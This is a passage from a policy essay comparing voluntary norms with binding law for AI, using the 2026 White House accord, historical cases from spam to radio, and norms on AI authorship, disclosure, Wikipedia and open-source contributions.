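The accord has no penalties. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and relied on reputation to enforce it, telling reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". On 3 December the White House's AI task force added deadlines. Companies should have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

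A stricter bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would oblige developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The accord offered the White House outside auditors without legally requiring developers to accept them. Duball calls the accord a stopgap in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, since Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the ideas for laws in an earlier House report.

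The impasse continued after the signing. Baird (2026) wrote in late October, in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, that Congress and the president were still far from agreeing on what government should do. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by the November elections, and if it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The people involved disagree about what the accord is for. Its text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, wording that supporters and opponents of a statute can both accept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord only "a start". But Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled.

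It is hard to show that the accord displaced legislation. Trump had resisted new AI rules before he signed it, so the FRONTIER Act might have stalled anyway. Demand for legislation also continued. Six weeks after the signing, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reported that members of the incoming Congress wanted heavy regulation, though their bills would have to survive a presidential veto. If Trump uses the accord to justify a veto, the case that it displaced legislation will be much stronger.

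Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord more than most commentators do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. He also argues, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), that a federal law could help consumers and industry, provided that it overrides state laws and spares companies a costly patchwork of rules.

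That condition matters for the middle position because whether codifying a norm is an improvement depends on what the new law replaces. Suppose Congress wrote the accord into federal law, attached a small fine and cancelled SB 53. A norm would have become law, as the position recommends, but Californians could end up with less protection than before.

Critics object to the substance as well as the lack of penalties. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, complains that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended even if they were designed to do very little. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said reducing the harm would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Changing the race would address the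 weakness shown in the race model, because a promise without penalties does not change each company's incentives.

### Too many declarations

A pledge might also do damage even if it doesn't replace a particular bill. Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that each new declaration about AI weakens belief in all of them. Twenty-eight governments signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley in November 2023. Similar summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and at the last of these 88 countries and organisations endorsed another non-binding text. Floridi, a philosopher who has long supported soft law, compares this to printing money, because each declaration loses credibility if declarations multiply but enforcement doesn't.

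Floridi retells Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, but in his version the wolf is real every time and the villagers have learned that nobody will do anything about it. People stop paying attention to announcements that are always called "historic", and their distrust spreads to institutions that deserve more trust. Companies find it easy to sign and embarrassing to refuse, so they sign everything and change little. The public reasonably assumes that somebody is in charge, and campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles instead of pressing for law.

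The argument doesn't condemn all soft law. Floridi separates "iterative" soft law, which moves towards a binding rule, from "substitutive" soft law, which stands in for one. Decades of non-binding frameworks came before the EU's data protection law, for example, and shaped what it contained. Four signs suggest that a text is iterative:

- It expires or comes up for review.
- It prepares for a binding rule, with a date.
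- It gives particular duties to identifiable people or organisations.
- It requires some monitoring or reporting.

A text with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for law, though a text with all four can still fail to produce any. The White House accord does better on this test than its critics might expect. It gives named companies particular duties and requires reports, if only to their own boards. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which is something like a review. But the accord sets no date for a binding rule.

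Another pledge shows how much that omission matters. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were supposed to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*. In form, this is what the middle position recommends. More than three years later, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI.

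The Dumfries House Principles do worse on the test. In early December 2026 several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed to ten principles for "responsible development". King Charles III had invited them to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the text over the next two months. Developers promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control, and the principles also cover fairness, dignity and the environment. LaCasse reports that it is unclear how far the principles bind anyone. Four of those five companies had signed the more specific White House accord about nine weeks earlier, so it is hard to see what the new promises add, as Floridi would predict.

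Floridi's evidence is mostly analogy. Psychologists have found that people respond less to repeated warnings when nothing follows, but nobody seems to have measured whether AI declarations have the same effect. The claim that pledges falsely reassure people could be tested. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll taken from 17 to 20 September, shortly before the signing, in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. If the claim is right, that figure should have fallen after the signing even if the companies' conduct stayed the same.

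Floridi also says the argument would be refuted if successive declarations were shown to have made binding agreements more likely. SB 53 looks like a partial counterexample. Floridi counts the Seoul summit as substitutive, yet the companies' promise there to write safety frameworks closely resembles what California required sixteen months later. But the argument is mainly about agreements among governments, and it has held up better there because none of the summits has yet led to a treaty.

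The technology industry's earlier record supports both the middle position, since law did follow voluntary measures, and the case for early rules, since that law took fifteen years to arrive. According to Floridi, between 2004 and 2019 internet companies produced codes, advisory councils and ethics boards that barely affected decisions at the top. He advised several of them and regrets how little came of it. The EU then passed binding laws on data, digital markets and online services.

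### Where the three positions part

The three positions now differ more on facts than on principle. Nearly everyone accepts that some norms come before law and that some dangers justify a statute. They disagree about how well norms work until a law is passed, which depends mostly on the answers to four questions.

The case for starting with norms depends partly on whether they held in earlier technologies. If engineers, doctors or scientists usually kept harm low until legislators caught up, that record supports patience with AI. If law usually came only after a disaster, the record favours acting sooner, and defenders of the middle position would have to explain why its testing stage won't end in disaster too.

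The second question is whether norms hold among AI companies that are competing with one another. If they don't, people who would let norms lead can fall back on courts. The middle position can't do so as easily, because it depends on companies keeping a practice long enough for others to learn whether it works. If companies drop the practice whenever a rival gets ahead, legislators will have nothing worth codifying.

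The third concern is time. Learning by trial means some trials fail, which is tolerable when a company can withdraw a bad product and compensate the people it hurt. Advocates of early rules think frontier AI could produce an irreversible mistake. If they are right, turning pledges into statutes may take too long even if it happens reliably, and fifteen years would certainly be too long.

The last question is newer because all three positions were developed with people in mind, who fear gossip, remember slights and expect to meet again. AI agents now do some of the work that people did, and they increasingly deal with one another. If agents can form and keep their own norms, those norms might bring order to places that no regulator could watch. But they could also spread through a network of agents before any person noticed them, let alone judged whether they deserved to become law.

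## What happened with earlier technologies

Email, web crawling, genetic engineering, embryo editing and radio each went through a period without enforceable rules written for it. In four of the five, an informal norm came first. In radio, a formal system came first, then collapsed, and broadcasters had to rely on their own norms for about seven months. How well the norms held depended mostly on who could enter the field and how much someone could gain by breaking them.

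### Usenet and email

Usenet began in 1980 as a network of discussion boards, called newsgroups, which universities and companies copied between their servers. Nobody ran it as a whole. Users came to expect each other to stay on a group's subject and not to post the same message everywhere. Techdirt's *Talking With The Inventor Of Spam* describes posting to several groups at once as already something of a taboo by 1994, even for messages that were partly on topic. These expectations were organic norms, though people later wrote many of them down in guides to "netiquette".

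Users enforced it by replying angrily and by complaining to whoever provided the offender's connection. Complaints had some force while most people got online through a university or an employer, which could take away their access.

In January 1994, someone posted a message headed "Global Alert for All: Jesus is Coming Soon" to every newsgroup, according to a timeline of spam by the Internet Society (2017). Three months later Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, immigration lawyers in Phoenix, Arizona, advertised their help with the lottery for green cards, which grant permanent residence in the United States. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, they hired a programmer whose script posted the advertisement to 5,500 newsgroups. Users' complaints overwhelmed the lawyers' internet provider, which closed their account. But Canter and Siegel wanted customers and didn't need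 other users' good opinion. They claimed to have earned about $100,000 from the advertisement and wrote a book explaining how to do the same.

Some users retaliated by flooding a spammer's mailbox. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant, pointed out that this could crash the whole machine and cut off everyone else who depended on it. Responsible users generally disapproved of such attacks, though many made an exception for providers that persistently ignored complaints.

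A more orderly remedy was the cancellation message, a command to Usenet servers to delete an earlier post. People mainly used it to withdraw their own messages, but volunteers began using it on other people's spam. To avoid becoming censors, they judged posts by quantity, not content. Their measure, the Breidbart index, takes the square root of the number of newsgroups each copy of a message went to and adds up the results. The usual threshold for cancelling was a score of 20 within 45 days. A single message sent to 100 groups at once scores 10, which falls below the threshold. The green card advertisement, with 5,500 copies in one group each, would have scored 5,500.

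Email had no such command, so in the late 1990s administrators turned to blocklists. A receiving mail server checks the sender's network address against a shared list of known spam sources and refuses the message if it finds a match. The private groups that ran these lists had no legal authority, but much of the internet could end up refusing mail from a provider that tolerated spammers.

By then spam had become a business. Sending a million messages cost almost nothing, so a few buyers were enough to make it profitable. A sender on a blocklist could move to a new address. The Internet Society dates the first hijacking of a mail server to 1997, the year the US Federal Trade Commission held hearings on spam.

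Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, more than nine years after the green card advertisement. The Act banned false sender details and deceptive subject lines, and required commercial messages to include a postal address and a way to unsubscribe. It still allowed unsolicited advertising, so it was more lenient than the old etiquette. It also overrode a California law, due to take effect weeks later, that would have required the recipient's consent.

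The Act let officials and internet providers pursue fraud in ways that blocklists couldn't, but it didn't stop spam from growing. Common industry estimates put spam at more than half of all email in 2003 and about four-fifths by 2008. In November 2008 two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose customers controlled large numbers of hijacked computers. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once but recovered over the following months. Private enforcement probably did more than the statute to keep email usable, but by then it worked by refusing traffic and no longer relied on shame.

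### Web crawling

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, for example to build a search engine's index. In 1994 the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that each website could post a text file, robots.txt, listing the parts that crawlers should stay out of. Koster and others on a mailing list drafted the format as a voluntary standard, but the expectation that crawlers should follow the file spread organically among the people who ran them.

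Site owners could complain in public or block a crawler's network address, but the arrangement held mainly because search engines needed pages and sites needed visitors from search engines. The file also acquired some legal weight. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) notes that it began as a guideline but that people later cited it in copyright disputes.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, did not publish robots.txt as a standard until September 2022. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) points out that even then, the standard said its rules were not a form of access authorization.

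ChatGPT appeared two months later, and the exchange of pages for visitors has since weakened. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of how 900 American adults browsed the web in March 2025. When Google showed no AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result on 15% of visits. When it showed one, they did so on 8%, and they clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of those visits. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference, but publishers had reason to worry.

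Many sites began to restrict AI crawlers. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text under these restrictions rose from almost nothing to more than 5% in the training collections that *terms.txt* discusses, and to over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

AI bots ignored robots.txt about 30% of the time in late 2025, according to TollBit, a company that sells licences for web content and so has an interest in the finding. For ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, the figure was up to 42%, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Digiday, reporting on the same research, said AI bots made one visit for every 31 human visits by the end of the year, up from one in 50 two quarters earlier.

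TollBit reported that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that the sites had disallowed. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) adds that ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named it. The 15% figure covers only one region and one type of bot, so the fall from 30% doesn't show that behaviour improved.

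Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, set up their own websites and logged every request, so they didn't have to rely on a company with something to sell. From September to November 2026, they asked AI services questions about pages on these sites. For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour. The researchers saw no request for the file from OpenAI's fetcher, and none that they could attribute to xAI's. The test sites allowed every crawler, so the experiment shows which fetchers look for instructions, but not whether any would break a ban.

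Some of this is a dispute about what the norm covers. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page, and nobody expects an ordinary browser to consult the file. Perplexity and Google treat their own user-triggered fetchers similarly, but Anthropic has said that all its bots respect the file. The comparison with a browser is reasonable up to a point, but Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the pages they fetch for one user and use them to answer other people's questions, which no browser does. They also found that xAI's fetcher identifies itself as a normal browser, so a site owner can't easily tell whom to blame.

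In December 2023 the EFF, a digital rights group, argued that scraping pages to train AI was still lawful, but that people could consider it rude and that norms about it were developing.

The IETF has been working on a successor to robots.txt since January 2025. One reason is that robots.txt covers crawling but not what a company later does with a page, as Google explained in a video described in Southern's *Google's Illyes* (2026). An IETF working group released a draft for final comments in September 2025, but several participants raised fundamental objections. The main one, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), is that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout, so a preference about "AI" does little to clarify which uses a publisher objects to.

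The group then tried to define a category for AI output, but that proposal also failed, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026). By August 2026, Keller and Thomson's draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), covered only training and search. It still lacked consensus, and it let anyone who received a preference decide whether to follow it.

Four companies then went ahead on their own. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a short draft by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic. The draft lets a website refuse AI training by every participating company with a single entry in robots.txt. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will honour the entry from February 2027 and that Google plans to do so early that year. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no exact date.

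Meta has not committed to the training opt-out token, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. Critics complain that the draft permits training unless a site objects, and that the companies haven't promised to stop buying material from other firms' scrapers. The draft also doesn't cover fetching pages in real time, the issue on which the companies disagree most.

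Formal rules have so far been introduced piecemeal. EU copyright law requires publishers to express opt-outs from data mining in a machine-readable form, as IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* explains, so a text file can now have legal consequences. British rules require Google to let publishers withdraw their content from its AI search features, according to The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*. These rules apply only to Google, and controls for individual pages are due in March 2027.

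Blocking may be more effective. Cloudflare, whose network serves more than 20% of web domains, changed its defaults for new sites on 15 September 2026. On those sites, it blocks training crawlers and AI agents from pages with advertisements unless the owner chooses otherwise. This is close to what blocklists did for email. Blocking may also reduce the sites' traffic. PPC Land cites research in which news publishers that used robots.txt to block AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

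### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA). Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from another organism, such as a tumour virus, might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the committee. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. This norm began as soft law because a small group drafted it, although Berg had already postponed such an experiment.

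In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the moratorium with containment matched to each experiment's risk. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

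During the moratorium only other scientists could punish a breach, yet Berg later recalled that researchers everywhere had observed it. They had good reasons to. Few laboratories could do the work, and the people in them knew one another. A scientist who cheated would gain little without publishing, and publishing would reveal the breach. The delay was also short, and an escaped microbe would probably infect laboratory staff first. Lawyers at Asilomar warned participants that they could be liable for accidents, and many scientists expected Congress to step in if they did nothing.

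Even at the start, the norm was less voluntary than it looked. The 1974 letter had asked the NIH to write guidelines, so anyone tempted to break the norm knew that the main funder would soon take a position. From 1976, a laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its grants, which for most American university biologists would have been worse than a moderate fine. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and lost NIH funding as a result. Private companies didn't depend on NIH grants, so the guidelines remained voluntary for them.

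Commercial and scientific rivalry strained the guidelines. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) before the NIH had certified it. The team said it destroyed the material and started again with an approved plasmid.

Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory there. The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence of safety built up. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can hold back when they don't know how dangerous their work is, but poor evidence that a norm can prevent a disaster, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared.

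### Human germline editing

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so a person who grows from it can pass the change on to their children. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists described a cheap and fairly precise editing method called CRISPR. In December 2015 American, British and Chinese academies convened a summit in Washington. Its organisers stated that it would be "irresponsible" to use germline editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The statement was soft law, but it expressed a view that most scientists in the field already held.

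Colleagues, universities and journals were left to enforce it. Many countries already banned the practice by law. China's 2003 guidelines ruled it out but carried no specific penalty.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV. A third child followed in 2019. Several American scientists had known about the plan, and some had advised against it, but none raised a public alarm. They had no obvious body to tell, and someone who reports a colleague bears the whole burden of doing so. He Jiankui also seems to have expected acclaim, so the threat of disapproval did not deter him.

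Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and the university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, or about $430,000. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because no criminal statute dealt with editing embryos. China then adopted one, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can face up to seven years in prison.

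The norm was widely followed. Many laboratories could use CRISPR, but only one team is known to have produced edited children. Still, nobody can undo those edits, and punishing the scientist did nothing for the girls. The later law added a penalty that scientists can see in advance, which matters more for irreversible harm than a severe reaction afterwards.

### American radio

American radio started with formal rules and then lost them. The Radio Act of 1912 required every station to have a federal licence, and in the early 1920s Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, assigned broadcasters their frequencies. Broadcasters generally accepted that the first to use a frequency could keep it, and they bought and sold stations on that understanding.

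In April 1926 a federal court ruled that Hoover could not punish the Zenith Radio Corporation for moving its Chicago station to a frequency reserved for Canada. In July the acting attorney general agreed that the 1912 Act gave the Secretary no power to hold stations to assigned frequencies. Hoover stopped trying to enforce the assignments and asked broadcasters to regulate themselves.

About 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, joining more than 500 existing ones. Some broadcasters moved close to an established station's frequency or raised their power, and listeners in large cities could hear two programmes at once. Established stations could complain, but a new station that waited for a free frequency might never get one.

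The owner of WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, sued a rival station. In November 1926, in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, an Illinois judge held that WGN had acquired a right to its frequency by using it first and building up an audience. He ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kilohertz away. The ruling turned the broadcasters' norm into an enforceable right without new legislation.

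Congress rejected that solution. In December 1926 it required broadcasters to sign away any claim to own a frequency. The Radio Act of February 1927 created the Federal Radio Commission to grant temporary licences where they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

The traditional account is that chaos on the air made the Act necessary. The economist Ronald Coase challenged this account in 1959, arguing that crowded frequencies showed only that nobody had defined property rights in them. Thomas Hazlett went further in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (1990), arguing that courts were already defining workable rights and that Congress acted to stop them. In his account, large broadcasters wanted protection from new competitors and politicians wanted influence over a powerful medium, so both preferred licences to property rights.

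The timing supports Hazlett, since Congress demanded the waivers within weeks of the Oak Leaves ruling. But that ruling came from one state trial court and concerned two stations in the same area. AM radio signals can travel hundreds of miles at night, so courts in many states would have had to reach compatible decisions about hundreds of stations to establish a complete set of rights. David Moss and Michael Fein have also argued, from the congressional debates, that legislators understood the property option and rejected it because they feared that a few companies would control public opinion. First use did not restrain newcomers during those seven months without a court to enforce it, but the period was too short to find out whether the courts could have established those rights.

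### Where the norms held and where they failed

| Case | Who enforced the norm | What strained it | When formal rules came | What they added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usenet and email | Users, volunteer cancellers, blocklists | Advertisers who didn't care about their standing | 2003, nine years after the green card advertisement | Penalties for fraud and a duty to let people unsubscribe |
| Web crawling | Site owners, and now Cloudflare | AI companies that send few visitors back | Only in part, after three decades | Legal weight for opt-outs in the EU; duties on Google in Britain |
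| Recombinant DNA | Other scientists, then the NIH | Scientific and commercial races | Funding conditions in 1976; no federal statute | Loss of grants |
| Germline editing | Scientists and universities | One team that expected acclaim | 2021, after the first births | A known criminal penalty |
| Radio | Broadcasters, and briefly a court | New stations with no frequency | 1927, after seven months | Licences and a commission to grant them |

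The most common problem was the arrival of people with no stake in the existing group. Spammers, some AI companies and new radio stations did not need the approval of the people who objected to them. He Jiankui was less of an outsider, but he came from physics and had little to do with the fertility doctors and embryologists whose work the norm mainly governed. Recombinant DNA is the exception, because a newcomer in 1974 needed rare skills and usually a grant, and both came from the established group.

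High rewards also weakened norms. Spam and web scraping became profitable on a scale that the people who set the original norms had no reason to expect, and both could be hard to trace. In the repeated game described earlier, a norm weakens most when the rewards for breaking it are large and detection is slow. Scientists who observed the 1974 moratorium had to give up much less, and only for a few months.

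A norm can also fail because a single breach is enough to cause the harm. Usenet survived its first spammers because each unwanted message did little damage and volunteers had time to invent better defences. The norm against germline editing of embryos had no such margin, so it may fail even if 99% of people keep it, which would be a success for email etiquette.

Formal rules mostly came after the problems they addressed, and they didn't always fix them. The NIH guidelines are the clearest case of rules that came before any known harm. They were also easy to revise because the agency could relax them itself, whereas it took an act of Parliament to finally free light cars from the Locomotive Act. People who want early rules and people who fear rigid ones can both cite this case, but the guidelines depended on a single funder with unusual power over the field.

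These cases can't show how often norms fail, because they are famous, and people seldom write histories of norms that quietly worked or technologies that came to nothing. Four of the five are also largely American. A fair test would list many new technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out, then follow the norms around each. Asilomar needs particular care, because much of its reputation comes from scientists who took part and were proud of the result.

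## Norms about using AI in everyday work

Editors, teachers, programmers and office workers had to decide how to treat AI as soon as ChatGPT appeared, in most cases without a statute to guide them. Their norms make a fairer test than the famous cases from history, because people recorded them as they formed, including the ones that had little effect. Mistakes also do little harm here, since a journal can retract a bad paper and a volunteer can delete a bad encyclopedia article.

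### Who counts as an author

By January 2023, at least four papers and preprints had credited a chatbot as an author, according to Stokel-Walker's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*. One credit was a mistake that the journal's editor promised to correct. Another paper listed GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. One journal rejected that paper, and a second accepted it after its human author made the changes reviewers wanted.

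Editors reacted within weeks. In an editorial dated 26 January 2023, Nature announced two rules for all Springer Nature journals: no AI tool can be an author, because it can't answer for the work as authors must, and researchers who use one must document it in the paper. *ChatGPT can't be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that thousands of journals had changed their policies in one week.

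Fewer people made the decision than that figure suggests, since one publisher can change the policy of all its journals at once. Editors were also applying an old norm, already present in journals' rules, to a new case, which is much quicker than forming a new norm. Matt Hodgkinson, a research-integrity specialist, told Stokel-Walker that a co-author must be able to agree to the role and take responsibility for part of the study.

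The rule against listing AI as an author has lasted. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which rejects AI authors. The committee of medical editors known as the ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026, and Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations* explains that the section bars AI tools from author lists. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, reconsiders the question for systems that can carry out research by themselves and still rejects AI authorship, because nobody can hold such a system morally responsible.

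Recent work in mathematics is testing the ban on AI authors. A 2026 paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argued that the whole company deserved credit for the result, and that it would be wrong to single out the few people who prompted the model and checked the proof. The paper complies with the ban, but readers can't tell from it which person is responsible for the proof. Some mathematicians would go further and credit an AI system that produced a valid proof, according to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*.

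An author list gives credit and assigns responsibility. In 2023 nobody had to choose between these functions when deciding whether to list a chatbot, because chatbots deserved little credit. A system that proves a theorem has arguably earned credit, even though it still can't take responsibility for the work.

### Declaring AI help

Editors agreed much less about disclosure. In February 2023, Wageningen University's *Can you credit ChatGPT as a co-author* advised researchers that Springer Nature and Elsevier would accept AI-written text if authors declared it, while the *Science* journals wanted them to ask an editor first. *Science* began allowing declared use that November. In 2026, MedBound Times' *No AI Authors, No Fake Citations* still found publishers' policies contradictory, with one journal requiring authors to provide every prompt and another asking only for honesty.

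Some groups are trying to settle the matter by writing stricter rules. *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, now requires specific disclosure and bans AI-generated references and opinion pieces, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). The Aperiodical reports that a declaration drafted by mathematicians and other scholars at a workshop in Leiden calls for full disclosure. One person involved told Scientific American that they had never seen so much debate over such a short text.

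Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed statements of AI use. The paper opens with its own statement, which lists fact-checking, help with the bibliography and finding words that the author could recall only by their definitions. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, thinks journals miss what matters most when they ask whether researchers used AI but not which of their choices it shaped. Trattner would have researchers keep a short record of those choices as they work.

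Few researchers seem to comply with even the simpler rules. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025), Yongyuan He and Yi Bu found that 70% of the 5,114 journals they examined had an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure. Yet when they searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, they found only 76 that declared AI use. Many of the others presumably involved no AI, but AI-assisted writing had risen steeply, and about as much in journals with a policy as in those without one.

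The preprint server arXiv, where physicists and mathematicians post papers before peer review, penalizes authors for failing to check AI output, which is easier to prove than undisclosed AI use. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of this failure, such as references to papers that don't exist. After that year, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their work before they can post it. This is a serious penalty in fields where arXiv is widely read, but it is unlikely to affect authors who check the output and don't disclose that they used AI.

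### Wikipedia's ban

Wikipedia's volunteer editors took more than three years to reach a general rule. In 2023 many thought a ban would be too harsh because AI also saved them time. In August 2025 editors of the English-language site agreed to let administrators delete articles that were clearly AI-generated without the usual week of discussion. That November they adopted a guideline against using AI to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025).

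In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors banned the use of AI to generate or rewrite any article content. Editors may still use it to suggest small corrections to their own prose and to translate articles from other Wikipedias, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Ellia Lebleu, co-founder of a volunteer project that cleans up AI text, proposed the ban. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed the proposal and that support was overwhelming. Editors had already agreed that something had to change, but earlier proposals failed because they found each draft too vague or too rigid (Tech Newsday, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*, 2026).

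Hannah Clover, another editor, told Adair that AI text had been "really frowned upon for a while" and that it was good to make this official. So an organic norm of disapproval probably came first, and a few dozen people then codified it. They had another reason to act after a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles earlier that month. Lebleu warned that an agent can cause disruption around the clock, on a scale no human editor could match.

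Enforcing Wikipedia's rules on AI takes far more work than adopting them did. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), editors used to judge a stranger partly by whether their writing was coherent and informed, but AI has made that signal nearly worthless. Detection software helps find suspicious text, but a high score isn't enough to justify a speedy deletion. 林's Taiwanese news report, *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (2026), describes how volunteers look up who added a passage, check that person's other edits and open the cited sources. In an article about a beetle, they found AI-written passages that cited real German and French sources that were off the subject. The French one was about a different creature.

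University teachers who assign Wikipedia editing as coursework have arrived at much the same method. Wiki Education, the nonprofit that supports them, tested a detector called Pangram on years of student work, and it flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's release. Teachers still treat a flag as the start of a conversation. Whitney Lew James of the University of Notre Dame traced some flags to AI text that was already in the articles her students were editing. Oliver Wunsch of Boston College has always found a claim in flagged text that fails Wikipedia's verifiability standard. A teacher can mark a student down for that without proving that AI wrote the sentence.

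### Open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change. Each project's maintainers review proposed changes and decide which to accept, so each project can make its own rule about AI.

| Project | Date | Rule on AI-written contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, a version of Linux | April 2024 | Banned |
| NetBSD, an operating system | May 2024 | Banned without written approval from the core developers |
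| QEMU, which imitates one computer on another | June 2025 | Maintainers decline them |
| Fedora, a version of Linux | October 2025 | Allowed; contributors take responsibility and must declare substantial unedited AI output |
| The Linux kernel, the core of all Linux systems | By 2026 | Allowed; an "Assisted-by" label names the tool, and a person must sign for the code |

Insiders proposed these rules. At Gentoo, longtime developer Michał Górny asked for the ban, and the project's elected council approved it. Copyright was a common worry because contributors to many projects certify that they have the right to submit their code, and nobody could be sure who owned what a model produced.

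The projects haven't converged on one rule, and they have little need to, because a programmer can follow Gentoo's rule in the morning and Fedora's in the afternoon. A similar pattern appeared in the naming-game groups whose members kept the same few partners.

Maintainers can reject a change without a hearing and bar anyone who keeps sending bad ones. But competent AI-written code is hard to tell from other competent code, so bans on AI code and labeling rules both rely on contributors' honesty. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because it was receiving so many worthless AI-written ones. In terms of the formula for keeping a norm, Stenberg reduced what a cheat could gain, which works even when nobody can identify the cheat.

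### What people lose by admitting it

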